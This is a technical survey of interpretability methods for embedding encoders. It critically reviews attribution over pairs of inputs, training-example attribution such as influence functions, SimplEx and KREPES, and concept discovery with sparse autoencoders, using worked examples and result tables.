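When the original BERT's token vectors were averaged without fine-tuning, matches between the two sentences' separators had the largest positive total score. They ranked first even though each sentence has only one separator, while noun pairs can reach a high total with modest individual scores because nouns are common. A match between separators carries no information about meaning, and this encoder's similarities correlated at only 0.47 with people's ratings, compared with 0.85 for Sentence-BERT.

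Encoders also rely heavily on repeated words. In the biomedical sentence pairs that Sentence-BERT rated most similar, the top word matches included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". SGPT, a similarity encoder built on a GPT-style model, gave more weight to the names of gene-regulating molecules. All three models compared were accurate for very similar sentences and worse for dissimilar ones, as one would expect if shared vocabulary drives the score.

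Words no longer repeat when one sentence is in English and the other is a translation into German, Russian or Chinese. The multilingual version of BERT did far worse on these pairs than on pairs in one language. Pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs contributed less between English and German than within English. Within German, the encoder matched "eine" ("a") with itself more strongly than "frisst" ("eats") with itself.

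Möller and colleagues, using a different method and other encoders, also found that the highest pair scores go mostly to nouns and verbs. Opitz and colleagues describe a 2023 study that provides similar evidence without using attribution. It used sentences with controlled structure and found that sharing the same nouns raised similarity more than sharing the same predicate did.

### Two images

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) presents methods that explain a pair of images with two linked heatmaps instead of a full table. The methods start from the problem that parts of an image can be redundant. For example, hiding the husky's face may barely lower the similarity while its body is still visible.

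Pairwise occlusion hides a random rectangle in both pictures at once. It uses 100 combinations of rectangles, covering 10% to 30% of each picture, and attributes each result to whichever rectangle probably held the more strongly activated features. Interaction-CAM, a modification of Grad-CAM, weights each of the encoder's feature maps by how active the feature is in both pictures together and by how well the gradients from the two pictures agree. A feature that responds to only one picture gets little weight. Averaged transforms changes one picture into an altered version of the other in steps, for instance by rotating it, and averages the gradients across those steps.

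Sammani and colleagues tested all three methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with SimCLRv2 in two sizes, Barlow Twins, SimSiam and MoCo v3. Occluding one picture beat pairwise occlusion in 25 of the 30 comparisons. They attribute this partly to the test, which ranks individual pixels, while pairwise occlusion gives every pixel in a rectangle the same score. Averaging over transforms also added little. On Barlow Twins with guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, the insertion score for one picture at a time was 0.703 for an ordinary gradient method and 0.705 for averaged transforms. Without guided backpropagation, both scored about 0.49. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from guided backpropagation, an older technique that doesn't involve pairs.

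### Captions and image regions

Integrated Jacobians also work with two different encoders, such as CLIP's. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) computed a score for every pair of a caption token and an image patch. With the same scores, a user can select the word "racket" in a caption and get a heatmap for that word alone, or draw a box in the picture and see which words match it.

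Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a row of padding tokens as references, and assume that these have a similarity of about zero with any input. This assumption may not hold for CLIP, since Nishankar and colleagues' koala picture had a clearly positive cosine similarity even with an unrelated caption. If the assumption fails, the scores don't add up to the similarity. Subtracting the references may still be useful, because it removes what the inputs have in common with them, much as subtracting COCOA's foil does.

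The table shows results for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO photographs. The first two columns give the areas under the deletion and insertion curves for the similarity, and the third gives the pointing-game score when the selected word names an object. InteractionLIME fits a simple model to CLIP's behaviour around one pair, and ITSM multiplies token and patch vectors directly.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top patch in the box |
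|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 79.0% |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 54.6% |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 34.9% |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 38.1% |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | not given |

Interaction-CAM found the right object in over half the cases but ranked patches no better than a random ordering would. This is another reason to distrust localisation tests. InteractionLIME ranked words about as well as integrated Jacobians did, and slightly better on a second model.

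Two further tests check the pairs more directly. In photographs with two different objects, both named in the caption, the score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A method that only outlined objects would not produce this pattern. In the second test, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in the caption with a plausible wrong one, which avoids unnatural pictures. On 100 hand-made examples, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and the score between the changed word and the original object's box fell equally often. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%.

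### Reading a table of thousands of pairs

Two 20-token sentences have 400 token pairs, and two pictures of 14 by 14 patches have 38,416 patch pairs. Because pair scores add up, a user can merge neighbouring cells without changing the total. Eberle and colleagues combined pixels into 8 by 8 blocks, but this still left 65,536 pairs for two small photographs.

Showing only the largest scores can mislead. For Möller and colleagues' best encoder, the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so the remaining token pairs must have changed the total a great deal in many sentence pairs. The researchers had to include 78% of the token pairs before the standard deviation fell below 5%.

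Adding up rows has a different problem, because positive and negative scores cancel. If the word "dog" scores +3 with a dog and −3 with a cat, its row total is 0, the same as for a word that matches nothing. Moeller and colleagues can tell these cases apart because they select a word or region first and look at its individual matches. But the user has to know what to select, and will miss unexpected matches elsewhere in the table.

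Some matches also involve more than two parts. In one of Möller and colleagues' examples, the encoder relates "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. The table has a cell for "not" with "bad" and another for "good" with "bad", but none for "not" and "good" together. The scores describe token vectors at layer 9, where "good" has already absorbed some information from "not", so a high score for "good" with "bad" may reflect both "not" and "good". Explaining earlier layers would reduce this mixing but require many more integration steps.

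Opitz and colleagues compare these attribution methods with two families of models designed to make similarity easier to interpret. One divides the embedding into sections with assigned meanings. S3BERT, for example, can show that "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" are similar in their concepts but differ in number. The other family compares sets of token vectors. ColBERT finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up the similarities of these matches, so its score is already a sum over token pairs. But the token vectors come from the last layer, so each also encodes much of its context. Sectioned embeddings require special training, and ColBERT stores many vectors per document. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians can explain an ordinary encoder with one vector per document, but they need two backward passes for every embedding coordinate.

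Opitz and colleagues think that none of these methods gives the one true explanation of a similarity, and they recommend treating each as a separate piece of evidence. For example, the table that links "not good" to "bad" suggests that the encoder understands "not", but in a 2024 test they cite, most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation.

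## Which training examples account for an embedding?

A training example can lie close to an input without having shaped its embedding. When a photo search matches a husky with a wolf picture from the encoder's training set, the match therefore doesn't show that the husky has its embedding because of the wolf picture. A photograph taken after training ended can be the husky's nearest neighbour, although it can't have affected the encoder. If the training set contains ten near-identical copies of the wolf picture, all ten will lie close to the husky, but removing any one of them would probably change the husky's embedding very little.

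Crabbé and van der Schaar's representation-based methods find training examples with related embeddings, and their loss-based methods estimate what would change if an example had been left out of training.

### Examples with related embeddings

The simplest representation-based method lists the training examples whose embeddings are nearest to the input's and weights each by its similarity to the input. All other examples get a weight of zero. SimplEx, from *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), instead looks for the mix of embeddings that comes closest to reproducing the input's:

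$$\min_{\lambda}\;\Big\|f(x)-\sum_n \lambda_n f(x^n)\Big\| \quad\text{with}\quad \lambda_n \ge 0,\;\; \sum_n \lambda_n = 1$$

The two methods can give opposite answers. The toy encoder $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$ gives the input (1, 2) the embedding (3, 2). Suppose there are three training examples:

| Example | Input | Embedding | Distance from (3, 2) | SimplEx weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.24 | 0.5 |
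| B | (0, 4) | (4, 4) | 2.24 | 0.5 |
| C | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 1 | 0 |

C is the nearest neighbour, but SimplEx gives it no weight because the target, (3, 2), is halfway between A and B. If B is removed, the best mix is a quarter of A and three quarters of C, which gives (3.5, 1.5) and misses the target by 0.71. C's weight rises from 0 to 0.75 although the encoder hasn't changed, so a SimplEx weight depends on which other examples are in the collection. A large remaining distance means that no mix of these examples resembles the input.

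The collection doesn't have to be the training set. The SimplEx paper suggests that a doctor could ask for an explanation in terms of patients they know. SimplEx also shows which features of each example matter to the mix, using integrated Jacobians, which Möller and colleagues later applied to pairs of sentences. Both methods depend only on distances or similarities between embeddings, so rotating the embedding space doesn't affect them.

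### Examples that shaped the encoder

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the encoder again without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this computationally infeasible in most cases, since a training set of a million images would require a million extra training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. If $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_{-n}$ are the weights after training without example $x^n$, then

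$$L(x,\theta_{-n}) - L(x,\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x^n,\theta)$$

The gradient on the right is the example's pull on the weights. $H$, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, converts this pull into a shift of the weights. The other gradient measures how much that shift changes the loss on $x$. A positive result means the example helped, because the loss on $x$ would be higher without it.

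TracIn avoids $H$ by using checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save during training. With $\eta_t$ as the learning rate at checkpoint $t$, the score is

$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(x,\theta_t)^\top\, \nabla L(x^n,\theta_t)$$

A term in this sum is positive if a training step on $x^n$ at that point would also have lowered the loss on $x$.

Both methods were designed for losses that compare a prediction with a label. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use the pretext task's loss, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. But that loss also depends on the decoder, which developers usually discard after training. For example, an autoencoder with one encoder weight, 2, and one decoder weight, 0.25, reconstructs $x$ as $0.25 \times 2 \times x$, or half of $x$. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivatives for the input 2 are −0.5 for the encoder weight and −4 for the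 decoder weight. For the training example 4, they are −2 and −16. With a learning rate of 1 and one checkpoint, TracIn gives a score of 1 + 64 = 65, where the 64 comes from the decoder weight. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore use only the derivatives for the encoder's weights, which gives a score of 1. This change doesn't affect the ranking of training examples in such a small model, but it can in a larger network.

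Even then, the scores explain the loss on the input, not the input's embedding. A training example could move the embedding a long way without changing the reconstruction error, and it would get a score near zero.

To check the methods, Crabbé and van der Schaar scored 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 test inputs. The highest-scoring examples shared the input's class much more often than the lowest-scoring ones, and representation-based methods usually did better than loss-based ones. Comparing classes is a reasonable test of whether examples are related to the input, but a poor test of influence, because a picture of another class may have had a large effect on the encoder and the test would count it as an error.

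### Why contrastive losses are harder

An autoencoder's loss is a sum with one term per training example, so removing an example removes one term. SimCLR's loss doesn't separate this way, because each image also appears in the denominators of the other images' terms as a negative to push away from. Crabbé and van der Schaar found no obvious way to extend loss-based methods to this case and applied only representation-based methods to SimCLR.

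Later work offers partial solutions. *TRAK* (2023) rewrites CLIP's loss as a classification loss, so that an attribution method for classifiers applies. *Where Did Your Model Learn That?* (Harilal, Rege and colleagues, 2024) replaces the training loss with the cosine distance between an image's embedding and that of a noisy copy. This distance involves only one image, but it omits the image's role as a negative. The paper computes only an image's influence on itself and leaves its influence on other inputs to future work, so a user can't use the method to find which pictures account for the husky's embedding.

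Influence scores can still help find redundant data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with BYOL, which trains one network to predict another's output, the five car pictures with the lowest influence were all copies of the same car. The scores were also stable, with a correlation above 0.96 between two training runs for SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins.

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) introduces ECIF, a method that accounts for both roles of an example. It estimates the effect of deleting an image-caption pair's own loss term and of removing the pair from the denominators of the other terms. To a first approximation, removing the pair from a denominator lowers that term by the pair's share of the denominator. The printed formula uses the reciprocal of that share, so a negative that makes up 10% of a denominator counts as 10 instead of 0.1,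 and one that makes up 0.1% counts as 1,000. This may be a misprint, but if the code follows the printed formula, ECIF gives the most weight to the negatives with the smallest effect.

The experiments don't show whether ECIF estimates the influence of training examples accurately. When a random tenth of the data used to fine-tune CLIP on food photographs was removed, retraining gave an accuracy of 84.93%, and ECIF's adjustment of the existing weights gave 84.87% in about a tenth of the time. But retraining gave 84.80% without the tenth that ECIF rated most valuable, and 84.83% without the tenth it rated most harmful. Accuracy hardly depended on which images were missing, so even a poor estimate of their influence could have matched the accuracy from retraining.

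Influence estimates have problems whatever the loss. Harilal and colleagues cite evidence that, in neural networks, the estimates can differ considerably from the effect of retraining. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the effect of retraining is itself uncertain, because the same data can produce different models depending on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. They propose predicting how the data affects the distribution of outputs over training runs. For encoders, the output would have to be something like a similarity score, because two runs can produce embeddings with the same similarities but differently rotated axes.

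*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse dictionary to trace a training example's influence to particular phrases and image regions. The method explains the outputs of vision-language models, not embeddings.

### Do different pretext tasks give different neighbours?

Crabbé and van der Schaar used nearest neighbours to compare the four MNIST encoders whose heatmaps they had compared using the label-free wrapper. For 1,000 test digits, they scored 1,000 training digits with each encoder and correlated the scores between encoders. The table gives averages over five runs.

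| Encoders | Heatmaps | Example importance |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and denoising | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction and inpainting | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Denoising and inpainting | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction and classification | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Denoising and classification | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Inpainting and classification | 0.32 | 0.07 |

The encoders overlap moderately in which pixels matter but hardly at all in which training digits are closest. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the pretext tasks do not produce interchangeable embeddings. In image search, two encoders with similar heatmaps can therefore return different pictures.

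But the two columns are not directly comparable. Heatmaps of the same digit are likely to overlap because its strokes are in the same place for every encoder. Neighbour scores are zero for all but a few examples, so high correlations are much less likely. If two encoders' ten neighbours were each drawn at random from the roughly 100 training digits of the right class, they would share one neighbour on average, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.09. Correlations between 0.06 and 0.12 could therefore come from encoders that both place an image near the right digit and differ only in which examples of that digit are nearest.

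The tables also don't compare two encoders trained on the same task from different starting weights. If their neighbours correlated at only 0.1 as well, the pretext task would explain little of the differences in the table.

The autoencoders' neighbours agree more with one another than with the classifier's, but the gap is small compared with the standard deviations over the five runs (0.01 to 0.04). Crabbé and van der Schaar think the gap arises because the classifier groups digits by labels that the autoencoders never had. For one ambiguous digit, only the classifier's nearest example was of the right class. The reconstruction encoder's heatmap gave little weight to the loop at the bottom of that digit, which may explain the encoder's poor match.

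All four networks were small, and the images were handwritten digits on a plain background. None of the encoders used a contrastive loss or a pair of student and teacher networks. The results therefore can't show how much DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder would differ on photographs. Crabbé and van der Schaar leave the comparison of state-of-the-art encoders to future work.

### Writing the encoder as a sum over examples

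KREPES replaces the encoder with an approximate model in which each embedding is a sum over training examples. Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, start with a trained network and compute a kernel $k(x, x')$, a measure of similarity between two inputs. It is the dot product of the network's derivatives with respect to its weights, so it is high when the same small changes to the weights would alter the output for both inputs in the same way. The approximate embedding is

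$$f(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{m} k(x_l, x)\,A_l + \gamma$$

The $x_l$ are unlabelled training examples called landmarks, each $A_l$ is a vector of coefficients, and $\gamma$ is a constant shift. KREPES first sets the coefficients from the kernel's principal components, which don't depend directly on the pretext loss. It then takes one optimisation step on that loss, which can be SimCLR's, BYOL's, VICReg's or that of Barlow Twins. If this step changes a landmark's coefficients by $\Delta A_l$, its influence score for the input $x$ is

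$$k(x_l, x)\,\|\Delta A_l\|$$

Landmarks with longer changes get more weight for every input, so the ranking can differ from that of nearest neighbours. For example, a landmark with a similarity of 0.9 and a change of length 1 scores 0.9, while one with a similarity of 0.5 and a change of length 3 scores 1.5.

The score measures how far the pretext loss moves the approximate model from its starting point. It doesn't measure what would happen if an example were missing from training, even though one of the paper's figures calls the top landmarks "causal". The score discards the direction of the change, so two landmarks whose contributions cancel can both score highly. Under the formula, a score is negative whenever the kernel is negative, whichever way the landmark moves the embedding, but the paper interprets negative scores as landmarks that repel the input.

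On the tabular dataset Adult-1M, the top landmark shared the input's class in 87.2% of cases, compared with 80.9% for the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. On Covertype, a forest dataset, the figures were 77.2% and 55.0%. KREPES finds more relevant examples by this measure, but as with the earlier test, a shared class is not evidence that an example influenced the embedding.

### Auditing personal data

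Zarvandi and colleagues used the scores to examine which columns of Adult-1M the embeddings preserve. For each person in a test set of 200,000, they took the five most influential landmarks and measured how closely these matched the person on a given column. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two values as a fraction of the column's range. They weighted each landmark's agreement by its influence, added up the results and subtracted the total for random examples. The gap between the two totals was largest for gender and relationship, well ahead of education and occupation. The researchers conclude that the encoder relies on demographic proxies for income.

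The measure favours columns with few values. If half the people in a dataset are men, two random people agree on gender half the time, so perfect matching can raise agreement by 0.5. In a numerical column where two people typically differ by a tenth of the range, random agreement is already 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1. Some of gender's lead may come from this difference. The encoder had no income labels, so the audit doesn't show that a classifier built on these embeddings uses gender to predict income, though it is a good reason to check.

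A second audit used FairFace, a set of face photographs with race labels. For 77% of Black faces, the top landmark was also a Black face. Only 30% of Indian faces had an Indian top landmark, while 23% matched Middle Eastern landmarks and 22% matched Latino or Hispanic ones. These figures are easier to interpret, but they also depend on how many landmarks come from each group.

### The price of the approximation

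A full kernel compares every training example with every other, which is impractical for a million examples. KREPES uses 1,000 training examples as landmarks for most datasets and 2,000 for ImageNet, or about two per ImageNet category. Only these landmarks can appear in an explanation, which excludes the rest of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.

The explanation also describes the kernel model, which may differ from the encoder. Zarvandi and colleagues trained classifiers on both. The kernel model's accuracy was between 1.1 percentage points lower and 0.9 points higher than the encoder's, depending on the dataset and loss. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was between 0.78 and 0.88 for the two models' class probabilities, so the models put about 89% to 94% of pairs in the same order. These tests compare only predictions, and two encoders can support the same classifications but place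 an input next to different examples, as the MNIST comparison suggests.

In a further test, the researchers used a classifier that labels an input by a vote among its 50 nearest neighbours in the original network's embeddings. Deleting the input's top ten landmarks from the candidate neighbours lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.045 to 0.081, compared with at most 0.0012 for ten random deletions. But deleting any ten close neighbours of the right class would also lower its confidence. Deleting the ten nearest neighbours for comparison would have shown whether KREPES adds anything, and only retraining the encoder without the landmarks could test whether they shaped it.

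### Prototypes built into the model

The methods described so far explain an encoder after it has been trained. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an encoder together with a set of prototypes, which are vectors that represent recurring patterns. The model computes the similarity between each input's embedding and every prototype. During training, these similarities pass through a small projection head before SimCLR's loss is applied, so the encoder has to distinguish inputs by the prototypes they resemble. A second loss term keeps the prototypes apart.

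The main experiments used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with two recordings from the same patient as the two views. The method learned 1,000 prototypes from these recordings without diagnostic labels. To predict diagnoses, it selects 14 prototypes for each label that respond more strongly when the label is present than when it is absent. It then replaces each one with the embedding of the most similar real ECG segment that has the label. A simple classifier predicts the diagnosis from a recording's similarity to these segments, which a doctor can look at.

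The table shows results on six ECG datasets. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged over labels. "Frozen" means the encoder didn't change after self-supervised training. The last column shows scores for a prototype model trained from scratch with labels.

| Dataset | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Labels from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
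| EchoNext | 0.810 | 0.819 | 0.805 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.805 |
| ZZU pECG | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.790 |
| PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| CinC Georgia | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| CODE-15% | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.962 |

The fine-tuned version was best on all six datasets, but the frozen version beat the supervised model on only two. Self-supervised training helped most when labels were scarce, and the method remained usable with as few as 256 labelled recordings. The audio results were mixed. On emotion recognition, for example, the supervised prototypes were 60.6% accurate and the fine-tuned ones 59.1%.

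Seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from ProtoSSL and the supervised model on PTB-XL without knowing which model each came from. They rated 91.4% of ProtoSSL's frozen prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of the supervised model's, although the supervised model predicted more accurately. They also accepted 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches between a prototype and a patient's ECG, compared with 67.9% of the supervised model's. The p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest the test can give with seven people, so all seven must have favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. However, the study included only cases that both models had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the prototypes would help a doctor notice a model's mistake.

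The prototypes can reduce accuracy. With 14 per label, the frozen model did worse on four of the six datasets than the same kind of encoder without a prototype layer. On EchoNext, using 83 prototypes per label eliminated the difference when there were at least 8,000 labelled recordings. But EchoNext has 12 labels, so this uses 996 of the 1,000 prototypes, far more than a doctor could inspect.

The classifier computes its prediction from the similarities to the prototypes, so the prototypes are part of how it works, unlike SimplEx weights and KREPES landmarks. But a prototype only shows which real segment an ECG resembles, not why the encoder represents them as similar or which training recordings led it to do so. Song and colleagues also matched one prototype to the pretraining recordings without using labels. In several datasets, this prototype had independently been assigned to right bundle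 branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, and the retrieved recording showed the pattern typical of that condition.

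## Which concepts does an embedding contain?

One way to find out whether an embedding contains a concept such as snow is to train a probe to tell pictures with snow from pictures without it. If the probe works on new pictures, the embeddings must contain information about snow, or about something that usually comes with it, such as pale colours.

The information doesn't need its own coordinate. Neither output of the toy encoder $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$ equals $x_1$, but a probe that subtracts the second output from the first recovers $x_1$ exactly.

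Visual probing, a framework presented at the IJCAI conference in 2021, applied this approach to self-supervised image encoders. Its probing tasks come from research on language, so they require visual counterparts of words, which are constructed from parts of images.

A probe needs labelled examples and can only find concepts that the user thought to test. Finding a concept also doesn't show that it has much effect. Suppose an encoder's first output is 10 for a dog and −10 for a cat, and its second is 0.1 with snow and −0.1 without. A probe can detect snow perfectly from the second output. But adding snow to a dog picture only moves its embedding from (10, −0.1) to (10, 0.1). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.9998, so a search engine would return nearly the same results for both.

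### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for concepts without using labels. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space and that an embedding is a sum of a few of these directions. There can be many more directions than coordinates, as long as only a few are active for each input. When there are, a single coordinate responds to many unrelated concepts. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) tests the hypothesis on image encoders.

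An SAE has an encoder and a decoder of its own, each a single layer. For an embedding $e$, they compute

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b)\big), \qquad \hat e = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every SAE feature a score. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest scores, which become the activations $z_j$, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_j$ by its activation, then sums the results and a learned offset $b$. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the reconstruction error $\|e - \hat e\|^2$. An older version keeps every positive score and penalises the sum of the activations in the loss.

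An SAE with $k = 1$ and no offset might have three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the embedding. For the embedding (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the error is zero. For the embedding (4, 3), the scores are 4, 3 and 4.8. TopK again keeps the third score, but the decoder returns (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 1.96.

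Researchers usually name a feature after what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Suppose this suggests "snow" for the first direction, "dog" for the second and "husky in the snow" for the third. The SAE then explains the embedding (3, 4) as one concept, a husky in the snow. Another SAE with only the first two directions and $k = 2$ would explain it as 3 units of snow and 4 units of dog. Both reconstruct the embedding perfectly, so we can't use the reconstruction error to decide which explanation is right.

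Rotating the embedding space isn't a problem for an SAE, as it was for averaged derivatives, because if the SAE's weights rotate with the space, every activation and every error stays the same. The SAE's features can still depend on the dictionary size, $k$ and the random initial weights.

### Categories in DINOv2

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked whether any SAE features stood for broad categories, such as whales, that were never named in training. They trained an SAE on each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 encoder, using the class token, a vector of 1,536 numbers that summarises the whole picture. Each SAE had 12,288 features.

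They compared the features with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy and includes every ImageNet class. For each feature, they listed the classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them. The feature's coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it. A single unrelated class can lower coverage sharply. A feature that responds to nine of a category's ten classes and to nothing else has a coverage of 0.9. If it responds to all ten and to one unrelated class, the smallest category containing all 11 might have 500 classes, which would lower the coverage to 0.02.

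| Directions tested | Number | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's own coordinates | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

SAE features reached almost full coverage about 80 times as often as random directions did. None of DINOv2's own 61,440 coordinates did, but we would expect fewer than one to do so at the random directions' rate, so this result doesn't show that the coordinates are worse than random.

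A feature that responds to only one class automatically has a coverage of 1, and it's unclear whether the 479 include such features. But in layer 36 alone, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that fully covered a category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. DINOv2 had no category labels, so these groupings must reflect how it arranges pictures.

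Still, only about one feature in 1,000 passed. Some of the others may represent concepts that the WordNet test misses because they aren't categories of objects, such as snow, stripes or a side view. The features in early layers were also mostly inactive. An SAE can therefore find some categories in DINOv2, but a feature picked at random is unlikely to represent one.

The activations also keep most of the information that a classifier needs. Olson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the SAE activations, and it reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.2% on the original embeddings. Accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes was lower with the SAE activations (66.3%) than with the original embeddings (75.2%). The SAEs were trained on ordinary photographs, and they seem to lose information about pictures that look different.

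### Do the features match concepts that people label?

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features with human labels for pictures from two datasets: CUB, which describes birds by 312 attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object. For each label, they looked for features that were active on pictures with that label and inactive on the rest. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of pictures activating the feature that have the label with the share of pictures with the label that activate the feature.

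An SAE may split one concept between several features, so Klotz and colleagues also scored groups of up to three features. Suppose 10 of 100 birds have a striped belly. A feature that is active on six birds, five of them striped, has an F1 score of 0.63. If adding a second feature brings the total to 11 birds, nine of them striped, the score rises to 0.86. Groups of features matched the labels better than single features for all four types of SAE.

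A feature can match a concept well by accident. Even an untrained SAE gets better matches as its dictionary grows, because there are more features to choose from. A feature that seems to match striped birds could also be responding to the reeds behind them rather than to their stripes. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as turning a solid belly into a striped one or removing an umbrella from a street. After filtering out bad edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes. A blind check suggests that about a tenth of the bird edits were still faulty.

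The features matched to an attribute should switch on when the attribute is added and off when it is removed. The final score is the sum of the net rates at which they do so. For example, net rates of 60% for additions and 50% for removals give a score of 1.1 out of 2. For COCO, the maximum is 1 because the edits only removed objects.

Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on this test, while SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings scored clearly higher on both datasets. Existing measures did not separate them as well. The monosemanticity score, which is high when a feature responds to pictures with similar embeddings, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from random activations. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of how well an SAE preserves each picture's neighbours.

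So training makes SAE features follow visible changes in a picture. But every SAE matched the labels much worse than probes trained on the same embeddings with those labels. The embeddings contain information about many attributes that no small group of SAE features isolates.

Larger dictionaries did not reliably help. For TopK SAEs on birds, features matched labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries. Their method can't assess features for concepts that nobody labelled, although finding such concepts is one of the main reasons to use an SAE instead of probes.

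### Can anyone say what a feature means?

Without labels, one can test a feature's name by asking someone to use it to predict where the feature will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues automated this test for SAEs trained on image patches. They divided each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and used a vision-language model to describe each cell. A language model received the descriptions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated the feature, and proposed a concept. It then used the concept to predict the activations in ten new pictures, five of which strongly activated the feature. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

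The tests covered 27 combinations of encoder, dataset and SAE type. The SAEs reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation in the embeddings, but the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the descriptions reduced one average from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on the content of the pictures. A low correlation may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or that the descriptions leave out the visual detail that activates it.

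The automated scores did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or with any measure of the dictionary's structure. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can establish that an SAE is interpretable. Their survey of human participants gives the automated scores weak support. The language model's scores and people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 pictures (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), and the survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water".

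These experiments are also a limited test of the linear representation hypothesis, which requires each input to use few directions. But in the simplest of the SAEs, about half the features were active at a time.

Another problem with names is that several properties often appear together in the pictures that activate a feature. For example, a feature might be active on pale tail feathers because of their colour or because the bird is in flight. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, separate such possibilities by changing the feature and turning the result back into a picture. If a patch has the embedding $h$ and the feature has activation $z_k$ and direction $d_k$, they compute

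$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, d_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting $\gamma$ to 2 doubles its activation. In the two-direction version of the earlier example, removing "snow" changes (3, 4) to (0, 4). Gu and colleagues add the change to the original embedding, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. A separate decoder then turns the edited embedding into an image. Increasing the tail-feather feature's activation made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature is about colour.

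To measure whether this helps, they took 1,000 features per benchmark and showed a vision-language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about each one. The model then chose which of two new pictures activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the model's accuracy for DINOv3 features, in percent. NABirds and CUB contain pictures of birds.

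| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Pictures with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High activation, plus edits | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
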